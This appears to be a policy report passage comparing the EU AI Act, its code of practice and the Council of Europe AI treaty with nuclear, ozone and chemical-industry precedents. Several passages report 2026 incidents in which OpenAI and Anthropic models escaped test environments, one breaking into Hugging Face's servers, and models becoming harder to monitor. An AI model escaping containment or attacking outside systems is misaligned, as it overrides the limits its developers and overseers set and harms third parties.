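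National governments began to fill the gap in 2022. They agreed their version of the Act on 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and left most of the details about general-purpose AI for later. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act published a response to that spring's pause letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but shared its main concern, and they promised to put rules for powerful general-purpose AI into the Act. Parliament adopted such rules in June. This is the most direct link between the letters of 2023 and a binding rule, though ChatGPT's popularity might well have led Parliament to adopt such rules anyway.

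In November 2023, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct based on the principles the G7 had agreed a few weeks earlier, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The three governments offered a voluntary text as a reason not to legislate, as the substitution view predicts. But in December negotiators agreed on binding duties, and kept codes as a way for companies to show they were meeting them.

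### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate other models.

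These providers must:

1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it to find its weaknesses;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
4. give the model and the equipment it runs on adequate protection against hackers and thieves.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists dangers including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The duties are short and open-ended, so someone had to work out how much testing is enough and how late a report can be before the delay is "undue".

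### How the code fills in the detail

Legislators left that job to a code of practice. Independent experts, with Yoshua Bengio among the chairs, drafted it and took comments from nearly a thousand participants, including the companies. They missed the Act's May 2025 deadline and finished on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with systemic risk, so it concerns a small number of developers. The table shows how it turns the Act's duties into steps, and where companies had taken or promised similar steps before.

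| Duty in the Act | Main steps in the code | Earlier company practice |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risk | Write a safety framework, set measurable risk tiers in advance, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Anthropic's 2023 policy and the Seoul commitments had the framework, the thresholds and the promise to stop |
| Evaluate the model | Draw out its full abilities in tests, and bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found | Several frameworks covered full testing; the White House commitments of 2023 included outside testers |
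| Protect the model | Set a security goal that covers outside criminals and the company's own staff | The White House commitments covered model weights; Anthropic's policy tied security to capability |
| Report serious incidents | Make a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Almost none |
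| Keep records for the authorities | Give the AI Office the framework and a report on each model | Companies published model cards, but chose what to put in them |

Most of the code's safety chapter came from the companies' own frameworks, judging by how closely it resembles them, the companies' part in the drafting, and the fact that most of the frameworks were already public when the experts finished. The main additions are deadlines for reporting incidents and regular reports to a regulator.

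The code changed who sees a company's safety steps more than it changed the steps themselves. A company that signed the Seoul commitments decided how much of its reasoning to publish, and nobody could require it to disclose the rest. Under the code, it must give the AI Office its framework and explain how it decided that a model's risk was acceptable. However, it still sets its own risk tiers. An official who thinks a tier is too lenient has to argue that the company has failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, because neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical limit for acceptable risk.

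### Why companies can refuse to sign

The code is optional because it is only one way of meeting the duties. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have confirmed that it is adequate. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which should reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign must use other adequate means to show that they comply.

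The code is somewhere between a voluntary commitment and a binding rule. Companies don't have to sign it, but they must meet the duties either through the code or in another way, and an authority can punish those that don't.

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the Commission had named 26 companies as the first signatories of the code. The Commission's later list has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which had called the copyright provisions an overreach, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

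Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines than companies that refused to sign, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some basis, since the AI Act lets the Commission take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. But Meta refused to sign and continued to offer models in Europe.

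Signing the code is weak evidence that a company follows good safety practice. xAI accepted the safety chapter in 2025, and a year later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave its safety framework a D. Mistral failed to publish the framework it had promised at Seoul, and nobody could penalise it. If any of its models counts as having systemic risk, Mistral must now give the AI Office a framework, and the Office can act if it doesn't.

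### The Commission's powers and its first cases

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can also be fined for refusing to hand over information.

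The powers took effect during the summer's break-ins. Brando Benifei, a member of Parliament who helped steer the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' stage"). If he was right, OpenAI either did not think it had a duty to report the attack or did not comply with it. In either case, the Commission could not yet have fined it in July.

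Enforcement has since advanced in small steps. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the Office, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. He now finds that the Office expects companies to have their documents ready. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recalls"), observed that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

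In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already given it documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Later questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, as well as reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

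By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company, fined anyone under these rules or removed a model from the market. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

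### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models broke out during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

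The text offers some support for that. Providers must address systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that has broken into another company's servers has acted in the real world. But legislators seem to have had planned trials in mind, and OpenAI did not plan to attack Hugging Face. If the same model was already on sale in Europe, the Commission's case would be stronger, because the provider's duties would already have applied to it.

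If the Commission loses this argument, the EU's exemption for tests will leave out most near misses, much as California's requirement of actual harm does. The Commission can still ask companies questions until the argument is settled. It can also demand access to models from any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. Britain had no such power when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers.

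### What the EU postponed

In 2026 the EU delayed a large part of the AI Act through an amending law called the AI Omnibus. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready.

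Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. So the high-risk rules, the oldest part of the Act, on which the Commission had worked since before 2021, have fallen behind the part that legislators added late. One reason may be that the frontier rules had a code based on existing practice and a single enforcer in Brussels, whereas the high-risk rules need standards for many industries and an authority in every member state. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact.

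The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one place, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people who have not consented. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. American companies had made only voluntary promises to the White House on this subject.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The treaty, called the Framework Convention on AI for short, is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe started preparatory work on it in 2019, well before the alarm of 2023. The Council's 46 members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. According to the newsletter Data Phoenix, 68 representatives of civil society, industry and other organisations also took part. The treaty covers the whole life of an AI system, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts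 first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes, but it has no provisions specific to frontier models.

A country that ratifies a treaty accepts a duty under international law to carry it out. None of the summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi created any such duty. A country that only signs a treaty mostly commits not to undermine it while deciding whether to ratify.

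Countries that ratify the Council of Europe treaty must make sure the use of AI respects principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy and accountability. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected should have a remedy, and each country must have ways to assess and reduce risks. It must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But it need only "adopt or maintain" appropriate measures, so a government may conclude that its existing laws are enough.

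The hardest dispute over the Council of Europe treaty was whether it should apply to private companies. The United States, with support from several other non-EU countries, wanted it to cover public authorities and let each state decide whether to include companies. The European Commission and campaigners wanted companies covered everywhere. Under the compromise, every party must apply the treaty in full to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures".

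The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations, which show how much choice the treaty gives parties in how they cover private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to them. The EU will do so by enforcing its AI Act, so the treaty adds little to what companies in the EU must already do. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. If the United States ratified the treaty, it could make the same choice and cite the voluntary accord its companies signed at the White House, though other parties might dispute that the accord was an appropriate measure.

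**National security.** No party has to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, provided it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. A country's intelligence service could therefore use AI for mass surveillance without applying the treaty's safeguards, although other human rights treaties would still bind the country. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption.

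The Council of Europe's drafters wrote a more careful research exemption than the EU's did. Their treaty exempts systems still in development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A court could more easily apply that wording to the summer's break-ins, but the treaty is not in force and has no court.

### One ratification out of five

By late October 2026 the EU and 20 countries had signed the treaty, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. Even if four more countries ratified it this month, it could not enter into force before April 2027.

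None of the EU's 27 member states has signed the treaty separately, because the EU signed for the bloc. Of the 19 other members of the Council of Europe, 15 have signed, so the three ratifications needed from Council members will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Britain and Moldova. This looks achievable, but it would not bring in the United States, which did most to shape the clause on companies. The European negotiators accepted a weaker text partly to keep American support. The Biden administration signed the treaty in September 2024, but President Trump has since rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

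### How the European texts rate

| | AI Act, on systemic risk | Code of practice | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | High: a breach is unlawful | Low in itself, but following it is the simplest way to comply with the Act | High for parties once in force; at present nobody is bound to carry it out |
| Precision | Low to moderate: exact about which models, open about how much safety | Moderate to high: deadlines and procedures, but companies set their own risk tiers | Low: broad principles, with wide choice over companies |
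| Delegation | High: the AI Office investigates and fines, and EU courts can review its decisions | Moderate: the AI Office checks whether signatories follow it | Low: a conference of the parties reads national reports and discusses them |

A binding text can require less than a voluntary one. A country that ratifies the treaty may well meet all its obligations without changing anything, if it decides that its existing laws already protect people, takes unspecified measures on companies and files its reports on time. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it must test its models, bring in outsiders and report a serious breach within five days.

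The two instruments also have different origins. The EU passed the AI Act and then drew the details of the code from what companies were already doing. This supports the stepping-stone view for the content of the rules, but the Commission proposed the Act more than two years before any company published a safety framework. The treaty grew out of earlier human rights work and owes little to the pledges.

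### Cost, delay and vagueness

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules put European firms at a disadvantage. Their complaint had some merit for the high-risk rules, and the EU later granted much of what they wanted. It is less persuasive for frontier models, because the safety chapter applies to only a few developers, most of them large and already doing much of what it contains. Mistral signed the chapter within weeks of asking for the pause. The burden could grow as cheaper computing takes more companies past the fixed threshold of 10^25 operations, though the Commission can raise the threshold.

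The complaint about delay is harder to answer. More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and its first power to fine a frontier developer. In that time companies went from the first ChatGPT to models that break into other firms' systems. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Defenders can reply that most of the delay came before general-purpose models were a serious part of the law, and that enforcement began less than three years after political agreement. California passed a bill less than a year after vetoing an earlier one, but the new bill left out the power to demand a model or withdraw it.

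Critics of the Act's vagueness worry most about who checks the companies' claims. In November 2026 the research group Pour Demain, two other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company had used and how its tests had turned out. The law already allows for this through a regulation in force since 10 August, which sets out how providers must give the Commission technical access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A panel of 60 outside scientists also advises the AI Office and held a special meeting on loss of control in October.

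A lack of staff is the more likely constraint. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, and in July the Commission announced 38 more staff for the Office (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

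The Act's own history is one strong argument for open wording. The 2021 proposal covered the AI of its day in detail but had no rules for the models that soon mattered most. A law that fixed its tests in 2023 would probably have missed agents that escape from their test environments.

That defence is weaker for the treaty, which has no code to make it more exact and no office to interpret it. In March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor was concerned that countries would apply such general provisions differently. The Council of Europe can point to its data protection convention of 1981, which also set out broad principles. The EU later built much stricter law on that convention, but its first directive on the subject came fourteen years afterwards.

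## Earlier alarms: nuclear energy, ozone and the chemical industry

Governments first called for nuclear safeguards in 1945, and international inspectors first visited a reactor in 1962. Governments adopted an ozone treaty with almost no duties, then one with binding cuts two and a half years later. American chemical companies responded to the Bhopal disaster of 1984 with a voluntary programme, and researchers have since measured whether its members polluted less than other companies. Enough time has passed to see what came of these promises, which is not yet true of most AI pledges.

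### The Baruch Plan

In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic knowledge about atomic energy once the world had "enforceable safeguards" against its destructive use. Fischer (2007) describes this in *Nuclear Safeguards* as the first public proposal for nuclear safeguards, meaning checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Fischer writes as an insider, a diplomat who helped draft the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and worked there until 1982.

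Early in 1946 an American government committee asked the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants to design a system for controlling atomic energy. OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history, describes their proposal for an international authority with a worldwide monopoly in most of the major areas of the field. The authority would own the materials and plants needed to make a bomb. Any country with its own plant of that kind would be in violation, so inspectors would not have to work out how it meant to use the plant.

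Bernard Baruch, the American representative, took a modified version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. A few days later, the Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons before setting up the controls. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think there were more than enough causes to explain the failure. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946, at about the time it formally proposed international control, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology seems to threaten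 human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The same may be true of the support for an international AI institution in September 2026.

### From Atoms for Peace to inspections

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, Eisenhower wanted the agency to shrink the superpowers' stocks of bomb material by storing some of it, distribute that material for power stations, make sure the recipients used it peacefully, and act as a clearing house for nuclear knowledge.

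When the IAEA opened in 1957, none of these was likely soon. The superpowers were not giving up their stocks, nuclear material was plentiful, and scientists had already revealed most of the secrets at a UN conference in 1955. The agency could not yet check on peaceful use because it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Instead, it did work its statute did not mention, such as giving technical assistance to developing countries.

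| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1945 | Three leaders call for enforceable safeguards |
| 1946 | The Baruch Plan fails |
| 1953 | Eisenhower proposes an agency |
| 1957 | The IAEA opens |
| 1959 | Its board approves the first safeguards agreement, for a small Japanese reactor |
| 1961 | Its board approves a general system of safeguards |
| 1962 | Inspectors make their first visit, to a research reactor in Norway |
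| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| 1970 | The treaty enters into force |
| 1971 | The board approves safeguards covering all of a country's declared nuclear material |

The inspectors eventually had work to do for two reasons. The first was American control of nuclear supply. By the end of 1959 the United States had agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy with 42 countries, on condition that they accepted safeguards, and in the 1960s it handed much of the checking to the IAEA. India and its supporters distrusted international controls, and Fischer writes that they accepted them only when it was clear that they could not get American technology without doing so.

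The other was a change in Soviet policy. The Soviet Union had called safeguards a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries, but in 1963 it unexpectedly gave them its full support. Fischer attributes this partly to the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China, but above all to fear of West Germany's nuclear programme. None of these reasons depended on evidence that inspections worked.

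Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Negotiators could build on methods the IAEA had already tested at individual plants. This supports a version of the stepping-stone view, because an agency with almost no work in 1957 had a tested system ready when governments wanted one. It also suggests that a long time may pass before the major powers find a use for an early institution.

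Governments accepted inspections only with tight limits. Under the 1961 rules, inspectors had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit, and the host government chose their route through the country. West Germany and Japan worried about industrial espionage during the negotiations over the 1971 system, so inspectors could normally visit only agreed points in plants that the government had declared. In 1991, Iraq, which had ratified the treaty, was found to have been running an extensive weapons programme that inspectors had missed. Governments then decided that the IAEA should also be able to look for undeclared activity. Inspectors who saw only the models and records that an AI company chose to show them would likewise have little way to find activity it had not disclosed.

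### Where the comparison with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe defend the comparison between early nuclear technology and AI on several grounds. Officials took nuclear technology seriously as soon as they learned of it, but were very unsure what it would do. Many people, including many in power, thought it threatened human survival. Countries were competing over it, and it depended on complex, fast-developing science.

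They reject other parts of the comparison:

- **Who builds it.** Governments owned and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead in AI and will probably keep pushing it forward whatever governments do.
- **What it is worth.** In the 1940s nobody knew whether atomic energy would make money. AI is already an important part of the economy, and it is easier to enter the field.
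- **How visible the danger is.** Everyone could see what a bomb had done to a city. The risk of an accident with AI is subtler and depends more on theory.
- **How easy it is to check.** Other countries can detect a nuclear test, and controlling the supply of nuclear material disrupts less of the economy than controlling AI would.
- **When more stops helping.** A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from further warheads. AI has no obvious point at which extra capability stops being useful.

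AI is harder to check than nuclear material, and this difference is the most damaging to plans for an AI version of the IAEA. Inspectors can weigh uranium and take samples from the walls of a plant, but a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The nearest equivalent to uranium is probably the large stock of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model, but inspecting the chips would not show what a finished model can do. The difference in visibility has narrowed since 2021. The break-ins of summer 2026 gave governments real incidents to discuss, though none was remotely comparable to Hiroshima.

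Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the nuclear case is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made decisions at the time instead of treating the failure of 1946 as a forecast. This seems right, and the same caution applies to citing the later success of the IAEA.

### Why ozone went faster

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. When governments tried to agree on international limits, the Americans and their allies wanted others to ban sprays too, while the European Community preferred a cap on production. They could not settle this in time for the Vienna Convention of March 1985, so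 they left limits out. The convention committed its parties to research, to exchanging information and to "appropriate measures", wording about as general as that of the Bletchley Declaration on AI.

But governments also resolved in Vienna to keep working on a CFC agreement and to hold a conference on it, if possible, in 1987. They kept to that date, and the Montreal Protocol of that September required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the century. Unlike the Vienna text, which was binding but vague, the Protocol set precise binding limits. The parties could later tighten the cuts for everyone by a vote, without each country having to ratify the change.

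Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but researchers had not yet established its cause when governments agreed to binding cuts in CFCs in September 1987. The negotiators relied mainly on models of what CFCs would do to ozone worldwide. Stronger evidence followed within months and helped governments to go further. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries.

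Chemical companies cut back their search for substitutes for CFCs in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 the American manufacturer DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. The development of substitutes therefore depended partly on regulation, since companies had little reason to develop a more expensive chemical while the cheaper one was legal.

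A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont making about a quarter, so governments knew whom to regulate and could count what they produced. American producers also feared that the United States would restrict CFCs alone and leave their European competitors unrestricted, which gave them a reason to support international limits from 1986. The stepping-stone view predicts this behaviour from companies already facing a cost, although here the cost came from existing law and the threat of more regulation, not from a voluntary pledge.

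Parties to the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries that had not joined. A country that stayed out would lose customers, and would lose more as other countries joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to make the cuts and, from 1990, money to help them. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

The convention probably deserves credit for the timetable and for keeping the negotiators in contact. It probably deserves much less for the political will, which owed more to the new science and the producers' change of position. On a generous reading, it was a stepping stone that worked because the date for the next stage was already set. The Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds also had a target date, but it lapsed.

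Like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, AI has few leading producers, and rich countries could in principle bar models that fail a safety test from their markets. The comparison is weakest on substitutes, because a refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but nobody can offer companies an equally capable model that is known to be safe. Scientists could also measure ozone and trace its loss to particular chemicals, whereas there is no agreed measure of AI safety.

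### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that in such cases the whole industry often suffers if it fails to regulate itself. Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and government think are unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. AI companies now have much the same problem of a shared reputation.

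The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in the mid-1980s. The main American trade association adopted it at the end of the decade and made it a condition of membership. Companies accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste continuously, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

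Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, and other industries had based similar ones on it. Most did so before anyone had published good evidence on whether it reduced pollution, so emulation is the more likely explanation for its spread.

### Did members improve faster?

That evidence came from King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), which covered 3,606 American chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The number of these companies that were members grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

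The researchers used a federal register to which plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size, and its improvement was the year-to-year change in that score.

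Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a measure that typically varied by about 0.4. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test mostly reflects companies that joined or left after 1990, because the others did not change status. King and Lenox therefore saw only weak support for the claim that members improved more slowly, but were more confident that membership had not helped.

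The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Someone who looked only at the members would have seen impressive progress and might have credited the programme. The scores for the 2023 White House commitments have no such comparison group.

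When the programme began, members also polluted more than companies of similar size in the same branch of the industry. A company with a bad record has more to gain from a respectable label, and King and Lenox describe how a shared standard can be a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad performers look alike. However, the study measured only emissions, and members may have reported theirs more carefully. Its statistical models also explained little of the variation between companies.

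King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American electricity companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. An earlier study credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Like Responsible Care, the institute was a form of self-regulation, but it had the backing of a federal regulator. It twice passed its critical assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. King and Lenox infer that self-regulation may need penalties and "informed outsiders" who can investigate each company.

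### Outside certification

In 2002 the American association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that its members would have to be certified by outside auditors, and it made certification compulsory from 2005. Asked about the earlier findings by a student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, the industry replied that it had already replaced its old codes with a modern management system (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King's research seems to have contributed to the reform. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited the work with a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise".

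Later studies found no clear benefit from third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other plants before and after the program added certification, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents.

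Research on the years before certification is more mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents.

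| Study | Plants and years | What it measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606; 1987–1996 | Emissions, by membership | No faster improvement; weak evidence of slower |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278; 1988–2001 | Emissions, by membership | 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963; 1988–2001 | Accidents, by membership | 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants, or 0.66 by another method |
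| Vidovic and colleagues | 821; 1996–2010 | Emissions, after certification | None discernible |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136; 1996–2010 | Accidents, after certification | None significant |

The difference between accidents and emissions makes sense given who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and can kill its staff, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody checks. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. On this reasoning, AI companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises to protect their model weights, which are valuable to them, than promises about harms to other people.

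Certification may have failed to help because the auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing them, not that its emissions had fallen to any particular level. The same could happen with the auditors that six AI companies promised the White House they would hire.

### Whether promises weaken the demand for law

Responsible Care did not prevent legal regulation of the chemical industry. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. This would fit the stepping-stone view, but the figures do not show that the programme caused the laws, which might have come sooner without it.

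Membership did give companies some relief from existing law. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, studied visits by the federal workplace safety inspectorate. They focused on planned inspections because accidents and complaints do not trigger those. Members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly gentler ones, though their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. Inspectors seem to have treated membership as a sign of good conduct, although the evidence on emissions at the time gave them little reason to. Membership thus substituted for some enforcement, an effect that people debating AI pledges tend to overlook because they focus on whether bills pass.

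The best direct evidence on the demand for new law comes from experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which tested whether companies can use modest voluntary programmes to head off stricter rules. The experiments covered three groups that press for environmental regulation: voters, government officials, and activists reached with the help of the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

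In the experiments, a voluntary programme reassured even activists and officials. This is more troubling for anyone who relies on them to keep up the pressure, and more surprising, than if it had reassured only voters who had never thought about the subject. The experiments also allow a direct comparison between people's responses to different programmes, which the historical cases do not.

The experiments support the first step of the substitution view, that a promise can weaken demand for a law, but they do not show that weaker demand keeps the law from passing. People's answers about a hypothetical policy may change after a lobbying campaign or a disaster. The experiments also concerned the environment, where people have decades of experience with both regulation and corporate promises. In other experiments, however, hearing that companies had changed a practice sometimes increased support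 for a law requiring that change, depending on people's politics.

Economic theory suggests why companies that regulate themselves might delay public regulation rather than escape it permanently. In a model by Egorov and Harstad, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves the public some administrative costs but makes everyone wait longer for a solution. Whether the savings justify the wait depends on how much harm happens in the meantime. The wait may be acceptable for a pollutant that does harm slowly, but frontier models change much faster.

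If the finding about industry-wide participation also applies to AI, the pledges of autumn 2026 should have reduced the pressure on legislators less than a pledge signed by every leading developer would have, because neither the White House accord nor the Paris Declaration was signed by all of them. A pledge they all signed would be better for safety if the companies kept it, but more likely to reduce the pressure on legislators if they did not.
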